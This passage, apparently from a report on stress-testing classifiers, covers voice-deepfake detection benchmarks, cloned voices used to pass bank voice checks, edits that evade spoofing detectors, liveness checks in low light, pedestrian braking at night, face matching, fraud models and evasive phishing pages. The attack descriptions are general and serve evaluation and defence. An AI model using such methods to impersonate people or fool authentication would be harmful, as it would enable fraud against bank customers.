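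Results on the same test have improved since. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an EER of 3.60% for a system published in October, ranging from 0.48% on the easiest attack to 7.74% on YourTTS. A month later, the company Neural Defend reached 0.14%, about an eighteenth of T45's rate. Its model detected 15 of the 16 attacks at least 99.9% of the time, including those with either adversarial filter, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). The 2024 teams had a harder task because they could submit only once in the final phase and nobody had yet published results for each attack.

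### Speech from outside the challenge

Wang and colleagues later invited the top five teams that had used outside data to run their detectors on other collections, using 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each. Four teams accepted. One of the collections, In-the-Wild, contains speech by 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social networks and video sites.

| Test recordings | EER of the four detectors |
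|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone track | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% to 14.7% |

The detectors made about three times as many errors on fakes from 2015, made nine years before the challenge. They had evidently learned traits of the ASVspoof 5 collection as well as signs of fake speech. The detector that placed lowest of the four in the challenge had the best result on In-the-Wild, and the one that placed highest had the worst.

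Detectors' performance has fallen even further in other tests on internet speech. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online. Audio detectors' AUC, the chance that they rank a random genuine recording above a random fake, was about 50% lower there than on earlier tests, a drop that would bring a near-perfect detector close to guessing. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector did little better than chance on SpoofCeleb, a collection of fakes based on celebrity speech. The October 2026 system has an EER of 0.03% on SpoofCeleb, so a detector can do well on this collection. Suitable training data probably explains much of the difference.

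Some detectors still work against new cloning systems. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested a detector on speech from 138 such systems, and it was right 94.5% of the time, a point lower than in a 2021 study of 13 systems. People correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, about the same share as in 2021, but their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Call-centre staff could therefore suspect a third of honest callers, which makes them a poor substitute for a detector.

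### Compression, noise and changing voices

Telephone networks remove part of the signal that detectors rely on. A traditional phone call carries almost nothing above 4 kHz, and compression distorts what remains. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found that a detector with near-perfect accuracy on every ASVspoof 5 attack did badly on the full test because it mistook compressed genuine speech for fakes. A bank that used such a detector on its phone line would reject genuine customers. Training on the challenge's own data with added noise and echoes reduced the EER below 5.56%, the best result for any single-model entry.

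The October 2026 system handles compression fairly well. Its EER was between 2.88% and 3.49% in most compression conditions and 4.48% in the worst, and it varied much less between these conditions than between attacks.

Speech enhancement software, which can remove background noise, may be a bigger problem. The detector in *AUDDT* labelled 82% of genuine recordings as fake after enhancement. Some of this software uses neural networks that leave traces similar to those of cloning software. Wang and colleagues accept that such traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, and that researchers may need to redefine what counts as fake.

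Noise can also stop the speaker verifier from recognising the right person. In April 2025, Santander's voice system in the UK failed to recognise a customer who had used it successfully the month before. Staff heard crackling on the line and suspected her landline, which she depended on more than most customers do because she had no mobile phone and did not use online banking. An adviser made her £300 transfer, and the bank later replaced voice recognition with a security code. The Financial Ombudsman Service found no fault with the system and considered Santander's £50 offer fair (*DRN-6199715*). A single complaint does not show how often this happens.

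Illness and ageing can have a similar effect, because the customer's voice changes while the enrolled vector stays the same. ASVspoof 5 does not test for either. A bank could update the vector after each successful call, but a clone that got through once would then alter the vector and might make the next attack easier.

### From a ranking to a phone line

A challenge ranking shows which detectors can separate one collection of genuine and fake speech at the ideal threshold, but a bank has to set its threshold before the calls arrive. T45, the overall winner, would have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers derived from the penalties they assigned to errors. That threshold was −log(1.9), or −0.64, on a scale where scores can be negative, while T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1.

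Converting T45's original score *y* to log(*y*/(1 − *y*)) puts it on the right scale, and the system then rejects recordings with an original score below about 0.34. T27, which came third, had adjusted its scores in advance. Its cost was 0.14 at the fixed threshold, compared with a lowest possible cost of 0.09. A bank that installed the winning system, T45, without checking its scale would have been much worse off than one that chose T27.

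Rare attacks also make a low EER less impressive. If one call in 1,000 comes from a clone, then 100,000 calls include 100 clones and 99,900 genuine callers:

| EER | Clones stopped | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 2.6% | 97 | about 2,600 | 3.6% |
| 0.14% | almost 100 | about 140 | 42% |

An EER of 0.14% would be good enough for many banks if it held on their own calls, but the tests on other collections are a strong reason to measure it there first. Bank calls include spontaneous conversation, other languages and loudspeakers, while ASVspoof 5 consists of English audiobook speech. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) found that detectors with good results on older tests did not do as well on conversational speech or newer kinds of fakes.

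### An attack on commercial voice authentication

In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner published a test of Amazon Connect Voice ID, a speaker verification service for call centres. They enrolled 48 speakers with 30 seconds of speech each, then submitted 474 fakes selected for quality from ASVspoof 2019. The service accepted 69% of them. It had no spoofing detector at the time, so the test measured only speaker verification.

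The researchers also attacked 14 detectors from academic research. They edited the fakes to remove common signs of synthetic speech, such as unnatural silences, without needing to query the detectors. The most robust detector accepted 1.9% of the fakes before the edits and 11.6% after. The weakest accepted 66% of the edited fakes. The edits had less effect over a real phone connection, where they raised the most robust detector's acceptance rate from 1.5% to 6.0%.

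The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* publicised a success rate of 99% after six attempts against some of the less sophisticated systems. Kassis and Hengartner calculated that rate from a success rate of about 57% per attempt and did not measure it in runs of six calls. This assumes that attempts are independent, which is as doubtful for clones of one voice as it is for repeated attempts with one mask. When Amazon's service was combined with an academic detector, the calculated rate after six attempts depended heavily on the detector, at 9.6% with one and 95.5% with another.

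Kassis and Hengartner told Amazon about their findings, and Amazon added a detector. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* documentation describes the detector's output as a risk score from 0 to 100. The researchers left testing the detector to future work.

### Cloned voices on bank phone lines

Journalists have tested banks' complete systems by phoning to access their own accounts, starting in 2017 with an attack that used no cloning. BBC reporter Dan Simmons's non-identical twin got into Simmons's HSBC account by imitating his voice. HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints and that it would review how to make the system more sensitive, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*.

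In 2023, Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how he uploaded five minutes of his speech to a free service from ElevenLabs and got in after some adjustments. Futurism reported that the bank also asked for his date of birth, which a criminal could often find out. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice* warned that similar systems at TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo might be at risk, but Cox tested only Lloyds.

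The BBC's Shari Vahl got into accounts at two more banks in 2024 with a clone of her voice made from a radio interview. Her colleagues struggled to tell the clone from her real voice, according to Devlin (2024) in *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems*. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes three successful logins and no failures. She first played the clone to Santander and Halifax through studio speakers, then repeated the test at home with an iPad. She called from her registered phone number, so a thief would have needed her unlocked phone as well as the clone. Once past the voice check, a criminal could have learned about recent transactions and used them to pose as the bank in a later call to the customer.

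If the systems accepted 10% of clones and each attempt were independent, three successes in a row would happen once in 1,000 times. These attempts all used one woman's voice, and journalists are less likely to publish a failure, so the tests cannot be used to estimate how often the systems would accept clones of customers in general. The attack worked without expensive equipment or access to the banks' software. Retail Banker International reported when Santander introduced its system that the system could detect a recording being played, but it did not stop this one.

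Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID. Both banks said voice ID is more secure than asking customers what they know, and that they have further checks. It may be more secure against criminals who call in their own voices. Behr reported HSBC's claim that its system had identified more than 43,000 fraudulent calls in *HSBC Voice ID System Cuts Telephone Banking Fraud in Half*, but that was before voice cloning became so easy.

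AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives May 20, 2026 as the end of support for Amazon's service, so the product that accepted 69% of the fakes is no longer available. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, fraud consultant Simon Marchand blamed the withdrawal on a lack of expertise at Amazon. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* cites a small market and customers' concerns about cost and privacy law, so Amazon's and Google's withdrawals are weak evidence that cloned voices had defeated their products. Microsoft has since moved back towards the market. Its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) notice announced voice verification for its call-centre software from September 15, covering calls with human staff and with AI agents.

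## Tests of difficult conditions without an attacker

Darkness, ageing and unusual spending make classifiers fail without anyone's help. Testers can recreate these conditions and often find out how common they are. If a condition *c* occurs in a share *P*(*c*) of cases and the system fails in a share *f*(*c*) of those cases, then

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of *P*(*c*) × *f*(*c*)

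A stress test measures *f* for the hard conditions. The tester has to get *P* from elsewhere, such as crash statistics or customer logs.

### How testers choose edge cases

Test designers can start with past failures. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues searched German and Swedish crash records for conditions that a test of automatic braking should include. They also looked at photographs of crash sites and at images that cameras in Volvo cars had stored just before 33 collisions with pedestrians.

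The choice of records affects which conditions seem most important to test. In the German data, 72% of crashes between a car and a pedestrian crossing its path happened in daylight. In a Swedish database of fatal crashes, 57% happened at night, dusk or dawn. Counting deaths instead of crashes would therefore shift a tester's attention from daylight to low light. The German records also go back to 2003, before automatic braking for pedestrians was common, so many of them show where drivers fail rather than where the software does.

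A tester can also change one condition at a time. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, mounted a camera and a radar on a car and compared standard test runs with runs at night, with roadside clutter or with a target at a different angle. The camera detected the target much less often in the dark, but darkness had little effect on the radar, which sends out its own signal. One camera and one radar can't represent the whole market, but this design makes the cause of a failure clear. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, used the same design on complete cars. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, it describes testing eight small SUVs in full darkness, first with high beams and then with low beams.

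Some failures occur only when two conditions are combined. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and a dirty lens, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a test track. Six well-chosen runs are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two conditions, but they may miss a failure that needs three.

In a simulator, thousands of combinations cost very little, and a search program can use each result to choose the next run. It might look for the conditions *c*, within realistic limits, that minimise

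*d*(*c*) = the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run

until it finds a collision. Waterloo Intelligent Systems Engineering Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* (2026) provides versions of European safety tests that run in a traffic simulator. In one of them, parked or stopped vehicles hide three cyclists, who adjust their speeds to force a collision with the car. A search of this kind collects bad cases on purpose, so the share of runs that end in a crash is not a crash rate. Simulated images may also lack details that a real camera would pick up.

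### How an average hides a failing group

Automatic pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has almost no effect on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) gives results by lighting from the institute's analysis of more than 1,500 crashes. Cars with the technology had about 32% lower odds of hitting a pedestrian in daylight and 33% lower odds on lit roads at night, but their odds were no different on unlit roads at night.

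An average of 27% is roughly what one would expect if a sixth of the crashes happened on unlit roads, since 0.32 × 5/6 ≈ 0.27. But unlit roads at night accounted for 34% of American pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019, so weighting by deaths would lower the average benefit to about 0.32 × 0.66, or 21%. This estimate is rough, because a system that prevents a third of crashes may not prevent a third of deaths. Still, the average depends on whether the tester counts crashes or deaths, even though the benefit on unlit roads is zero either way.

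Separate results for each condition solve the problem only if each condition has enough cases. A car that avoids the dummy in all 30 night runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%.

### Liveness checks in low light and with automatic capture

The 2024 experiment by Howard and colleagues is a good example of a test that varies conditions and reports each one separately. It involved 634 paid volunteers and nine commercial liveness checks, each from a different vendor. All nine were passive. Each volunteer took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, under up to three sets of conditions:

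- In office light (600 to 650 lux), a staff member guided the volunteer, checked the picture and asked for another if necessary.
- In low light (0 to 20 lux), staff gave the same help.
- With automatic capture, an app gave instructions on the screen and took the picture itself, in light as bright as the office light.

All the volunteers did the automatic capture, and about half also did the other two. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a missing answer as a rejection and judged each system against the 3% limit using its result on the phone where it performed worst.

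| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Systems within the limit | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Good results in office light did not reliably predict good results in other conditions. System C rejected almost nobody in office light but two thirds of iPhone users in low light. On the Samsung phone, it rejected only 4% in low light, so a company that tested it on that phone alone would have missed the problem. System D had trouble with automatic capture, rejecting 5% of users on the iPhone and 21% on the Samsung.

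The light in the automatic capture part of the experiment was warmer and came more from the front, and the app cropped faces differently on Apple and Android phones. Any of these differences could have contributed to the extra rejections, along with the absence of staff.

### What the model predicts for a typical system

To estimate the effect of each condition on a typical system, Howard and colleagues fitted a model to the odds of a rejection, *p*/(1 − *p*):

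log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −4.27 + 0.70 (if automatic capture) + 1.40 (if low light) + system effect + phone effect

For a typical system and phone, the last two terms are zero.

1. In office light, the odds are *e*^−4.27, or 0.0140, which is a rejection rate of 1.4%.
2. Automatic capture multiplies the odds by *e*^0.70, or about 2. The rate rises to 2.8%, just inside the limit.
3. Low light multiplies the odds by *e*^1.40, or about 4, and the rate rises to 5.4%.

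Low light raises the rate more for a worse system. For a system one standard deviation above the typical rate, the same factor of 4 takes the rate from 6.3% in office light to about 21% in low light. The rate also varies widely between phones. The model's estimate for office light is 0.5% with a phone one standard deviation better than typical and 3.9% with a phone one standard deviation worse.

The model assumes that low light multiplies every system's odds by the same amount, which the table contradicts. System B did slightly better in low light than in office light, while System C went from almost no rejections to 66%. The 5.4% describes a typical system, and the plain average over all systems and phones was 14%. A company should therefore use the results for its own product rather than the model's estimate.

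Nobody tested automatic capture in low light, although many people who open an account at home in the evening will use it in those conditions. If the two effects added up in the formula, the odds of rejection would rise about eightfold and a typical system would reject about 10% of genuine users. The true figure could be higher if darkness also makes it harder for the app to find a face.

### Why helping these users can let attackers in

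The experiment measured how often the systems rejected genuine users. It included no masks or printed photos, so it doesn't show how many attacks the same systems accept in low light. System G's good results could come from an excellent classifier or from a lenient threshold.

Howard and colleagues warn that a company that rejects many customers may loosen the threshold. In an invented example, a liveness check gives attacks an average score of 0 and genuine users in office light an average of 4, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.80, the system rejects 1.4% of genuine users and accepts 3.6% of attacks.

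In low light, genuine users' average score drops to 3.41, and the same threshold rejects 5.4% of them. To bring the rejection rate back to 1.4%, the company would have to lower the threshold to 1.21. The system would then accept 11.3% of attacks, about three times as many as before, in bright rooms too.

The company could lower the threshold only for dark pictures, but an attacker could then get the lower threshold by turning off the lights. Brightening the phone's screen or asking the user to find a better-lit place would be safer, because it improves the picture without changing the threshold. Some genuine users will give up at that point, and a fair test would count them as failures.

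### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Tests of pedestrian braking show that a good result can apply to only a narrow range of conditions. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They combined four outfits with three levels of street lighting and two crossing directions, and did up to three runs of each combination. One outfit had reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a pattern that helps drivers recognise a moving person.

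The table shows the average percentage of its speed that each car lost before reaching the dummy, with low beams on. Any figure below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
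| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all runs, including a few with high beams, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time and the Mazda 88%. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs. The strips, which make a person more visible to drivers, kept the Honda and the Mazda from braking at all.

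The Mazda's results also show why testers need to combine conditions. With no street lighting, replacing black clothing with the reflective jacket raised the car's speed reduction from 30% to 53%. With black clothing, adding 20 lux of light raised it from 30% to 84%. With both the jacket and the light, the reduction was 62%, less than with the light alone, although a tester who had tried only the two separate changes would have expected the combination to work very well.

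Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips on black cloth as separate pieces instead of one human shape. They did not test this explanation. Roadworkers usually wear the strips on bright fluorescent material, which might appear different in camera images. Kidd and Spivey also suspect that the standard test dummies are part of the problem, because a carmaker can tune its software to recognise the dummy that every rating organisation uses.

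The American motoring organisation AAA tested fluorescent clothing in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Four newer cars each made five night runs at about 25 mph with the dummy in each outfit. The table gives the runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
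| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

High-visibility clothing raised the average slightly, from 60% to 65%, but it may have made things much worse for a roadworker in front of the Honda Accord. Five runs are very few, and a car that avoids the dummy 40% of the time would fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because the Accord gave no warning in any of the five runs with high-visibility clothing, but did in three of five with ordinary clothing, and another Honda, the CR-V, had failed to respond to reflective clothing in the other experiment. In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy every time in both outfits.

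The technology has improved quickly. When AAA ran the same night test on earlier versions of these models in 2019, the cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs. However, neither organisation measured unnecessary braking, so a car that often braked for no reason could still have earned a perfect score. Petersson and colleagues point out that designers of new tests must also consider these false activations.

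### Euro NCAP's robustness tests

In January 2026, Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, added small variations called robustness layers to its crash avoidance tests. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that carmakers can tune a system to fixed test points, and that such a system may do much worse after a minor change. In their early research, a few traffic cones at the roadside or a parked car considerably weakened some cars' braking in otherwise simple tests.

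Part of the remedy is to test more cases. One test, in which the car follows another car that brakes, used to have four cases, all with the same speeds and point of impact. It now covers eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact. Euro NCAP also checks the robustness layers in two ways.

The carmaker first predicts how its car will perform when the driver or the target moves differently, such as when a pedestrian walks faster. Euro NCAP then picks one of these changes at random for each scenario and tests it on a track. The car passes if it does at least as well as predicted. Random selection is useful because it makes the carmaker prepare for every change on the list.

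Euro NCAP relies mainly on the carmaker's own data from public roads to assess how a system handles changes in what the sensors detect, such as rain, low sun or different clothing, but it can demand a track test for some of these conditions. The system may perform somewhat worse in them but has to keep working. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes the track set-ups. The July edition includes poles of three thicknesses, parked bicycles and a rubbish bin near the pedestrian's path, and an oncoming car with its headlights on at night.

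Independent evidence is therefore weakest for some of the hardest conditions for an image classifier. The layers also count for only about 10% of the score in the two parts of the assessment that use them. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can get a moderate to good rating, and expect the layers' weight to grow in later versions, including the one planned for 2029. For now, a buyer can't assume that a good overall rating means a car will brake for someone in unusual clothing.

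### Weather, blur and rare objects

Researchers can test image classifiers on many more conditions if they damage stored photos digitally. The best-known collection, ImageNet-C, was the work of Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. For each kind of damage, the score compares the classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, an old network:

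corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same strengths)

If a classifier gets 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of images wrong as the blur increases, its error rates add up to 150%. If AlexNet's add up to 300%, the classifier's corruption error for blur is 150/300, or 50%. The final score is the average corruption error over all 15 kinds of damage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest kinds from dominating that average.

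The average gives fog and compression equal weight, although fog matters far more for a road camera in a foggy valley than for a photo-sharing website. An engineer should instead weight the 15 separate results by how often each condition occurs where the system will be used. Digital fog is also only an approximation of real fog, in which distant objects fade more than near ones and drops of water may settle on the lens.

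Real conditions are harder to test systematically. Perez and colleagues measured how actual darkness affected a car's camera but left weather to future tests on public roads. They also left out changes in clothing and type of target, because the software had learned to recognise real people and vehicles. A modified dummy might look like neither, and its unrealistic appearance would then be the cause of a missed detection.

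The main difficulty in testing rare objects is finding enough examples. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair in the road at night. A test would need about 300 such people, all detected, to show that the miss rate is below 1%. A random sample of street images would have to contain about three million pedestrians to include that many. Testers therefore search for rare objects or stage them. Euro NCAP's list of sensor-related changes includes other kinds of targets, such as lorries and standing electric scooters, but Euro NCAP again relies on the carmakers' data.

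### Twins, ageing and demographic groups in face matching

A face matcher's false match rate is usually measured on random pairs of different people, which almost never include twins. A rate of one in 10,000 therefore doesn't show how often the system would confuse identical twins. When NIST tested face recognition algorithms on photos of twins in 2022, the algorithms generally could not tell identical twins apart. A threshold strict enough to separate twins would lock out many genuine users, so a bank needs a check other than the face, such as a code or a registered phone, to protect customers who have an identical twin.

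Ageing causes the opposite mistake, a failure to recognise the right person. In many countries an adult's passport is valid for ten years, so the photo may be nearly that old when a customer takes a selfie. A test that takes both pictures on the same day misses this problem. A better test groups genuine pairs by the time between the two photos and reports the error rate for each group. Older photos usually come from older cameras, though, so some of the errors may be due to picture quality. Testers can check this by comparing error rates for old photos of the same quality taken different numbers of years before the new one.

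Differences between demographic groups show up mainly in false matches. NIST reported in 2019 that many algorithms' false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while failures to recognise the right person usually differed by less than a factor of 3. An overall rate can easily hide this. Suppose a system's overall false match rate is one in 10,000, and one group makes up a tenth of the comparisons and has ten times the rate of everyone else. If the rate for the others is *r*, then

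0.9*r* + 0.1 × 10*r* = 1/10,000

so *r* is about one in 19,000, and the rate for the smaller group is about one in 1,900.

The size of the gap can depend on the threshold. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live face recognition system that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used to search crowds for people on a watch list. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alarms between ethnic groups at stricter thresholds, but at more lenient ones the system produced more false alarms for Black people than for white or Asian people. A finding of no difference applies only to the threshold tested, so a police force that later relaxes the threshold to catch more suspects needs a new test. A test may also find no significant difference only because there were too few false alarms to compare.

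Results for liveness checks need the same breakdown. Howard and colleagues measured their volunteers' skin tone and recorded their age, race and gender, but published error rates by system, phone and condition. Low light could plausibly affect people with darker skin more, and results by skin tone in each kind of light would show whether it does for these nine systems.

### Payments that break the pattern

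A fraud model faces difficult conditions when a payment is unlike those in its training data. A bank that introduces instant transfers, for example, has no history of them. A model with one column for each payment type may receive zeros in all of them, and a decision tree may send the payment down whichever branch it uses for missing values. Before the launch, the bank can test for this by removing an existing payment type from the training data, retraining the model and measuring how many legitimate payments of that type it flags. This is only an approximation, because criminals may treat the new type differently from the old one.

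A sudden change in spending can increase false alarms even if the model and the level of fraud stay the same. In spring 2020, many people moved their shopping online within weeks when the pandemic closed shops. Suppose a model flags 0.5% of honest payments in shops and 2% of honest payments online. If the online share rises from 20% to 50%, the overall false alarm rate goes from 0.8% to 1.25%, an increase of more than half. Staff who could barely keep up with the alerts before would fall behind.

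Banks often watch for such changes with the population stability index. It divides payments into groups and compares each group's expected share *e* with its actual share *a*:

index = sum over all groups of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

In the example, the index is 0.3 × ln(2.5) − 0.3 × ln(0.625), or about 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change. The index shows that customers are behaving differently, but the size of the change doesn't reliably predict how well a model will perform. To find that out, the bank has to test the model on payments made after the ones it was trained on, as Melo and colleagues did with Feedzai's data.

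Honest customers with unusual histories face the same problem permanently. Someone who has just moved to the country has no past payments to compare against, and a seasonal worker's spending may jump every summer. Suppose new arrivals make 2% of all honest payments and the model wrongly flags 10% of theirs. If it wrongly flags about 0.8% of everyone else's, the overall false alarm rate is still 1%. If false alarms were independent, a new arrival who made 30 payments in a month would have a 96% chance of at least one, compared with about 22% for other customers. In practice false alarms cluster, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them would have payment after payment declined.

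Banks can find such groups by calculating the false alarm rate separately for new accounts, recent movers and people with irregular incomes. The records are incomplete, though, because a customer whose honest payment is declined may not complain, and the bank may then never learn that the payment was honest. To find more of these errors, a bank can approve a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline and wait to see which ones customers report as fraud. It will lose some money to the frauds in the sample. It can limit the loss by leaving out large payments, but then it learns nothing about false alarms on those.

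## Records from systems in use

In a test, researchers choose the inputs and count the failures. Failures of systems in use are recorded less systematically, in company logs, police files, recall notices and news reports. These records document real harm, but they include only the failures somebody noticed, and hardly anyone counts the unsuccessful attempts to fool the systems.

### Phishing pages that confused a working detector

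Phishing sites imitate the login page of a bank or another company to steal passwords. Some phishing detectors are image classifiers that compare a screenshot of a suspicious site with the genuine sites of well-known brands. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined whether criminals attack such systems with the methods researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no cases involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its working phishing detector.

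In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority of these phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the others and released 100 screenshots. Two of them tried to work out what each page's creator had done to confuse the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint their counts:

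| Apparent trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires knowledge of the model, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that they are decades old. These pages are good evidence that crude changes can confuse a modern commercial classifier.

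It is much weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, which the researchers admit they cannot yet prove. One problem is where the pages came from. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar detector at a company it calls Sigma. The detector treats a site as phishing if it looks very much like a known brand's, lets it through if the resemblance is low, and sends anything in between to a human analyst. A fully successful attack would score low enough to be let through, so no analyst would see it. If the detector in the July 2022 study worked the same way, its queue contained attacks that had only partly succeeded.

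The researchers also judged the screenshots by eye, so they could have missed calculated changes too small to see. Even if the 100 pages had been a random sample of the 9,000 and none had used an optimised attack, the true share could still have been about 3%, or 270 pages. The apparent tricks also may not have been deliberate. A blurry logo may be an attempt to fool a classifier or just a bad copy, and Yuan and colleagues remark that only the attacker would know which.

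### Whether the pages reached and fooled people

Another defence may still catch a page that gets past one classifier. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, includes the July 2022 pages in ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, the pages got past the image model, but other parts of the company's system identified them. The pages that Draganovic and colleagues obtained from Sigma did appear on users' screens.

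People may also spot what a classifier misses. Yuan and colleagues showed 235 participants ordinary phishing pages and another 235 a mixture of evasive pages made in the laboratory and real evasive pages from the set of 100. Both groups also saw genuine pages. Participants recognised the real evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. Criminals who distort a logo to get past the software may therefore deceive fewer people. However, everyone in this experiment knew it was about phishing. Draganovic and colleagues gave their 126 participants no such warning, and some well-made pages deceived most of them, including IT experts.

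In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran published detection models on about 451,000 phishing sites collected between 2021 and 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. The tricks they found were simple. Some sites omitted the logo, some changed its colour, and one spelled "facebook" in capitals. Most of the models did much worse than in their original tests. PhishZoo detected 78% of the phishing sites but also flagged 93% of genuine sites, which would make it useless in a browser.

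These failures show weaknesses in the models but not what the criminals intended, since there is no sign that the criminals had tested their sites against these seven models. The sites also came from a list of addresses that companies and internet providers had already reported as phishing, so any phishing site that nobody had recognised was missing.

### Why criminals might prefer simple tricks

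Optimised attacks take effort, and criminals gain nothing from using a more sophisticated method than they need. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so an attack with few queries may still take many hours of work. A test that counts only queries leaves out this time, which is the largest part of the attacker's effort.

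Working systems also give an attacker little feedback to optimise against. The same researchers describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, the first of which are meant to block attacks that depend on many attempts. The final decision combines several layers and does not come immediately. An attacker who posts spam and sees it disappear later can't easily tell which layer flagged it or why.

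### How many of the recorded attacks were crimes

ATLAS, often the first place people look for real attacks on AI, includes attacks that were not crimes. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) analysed the 26 attacks it held at the time. One was an exercise in which Microsoft staff obtained a model and its data, built adversarial examples, and used them successfully against a machine learning service in production. The exercise is strong evidence that an optimised attack can work on a live system, but it is not evidence of whether criminals use such attacks, because the team was looking for weaknesses in its own company's product.

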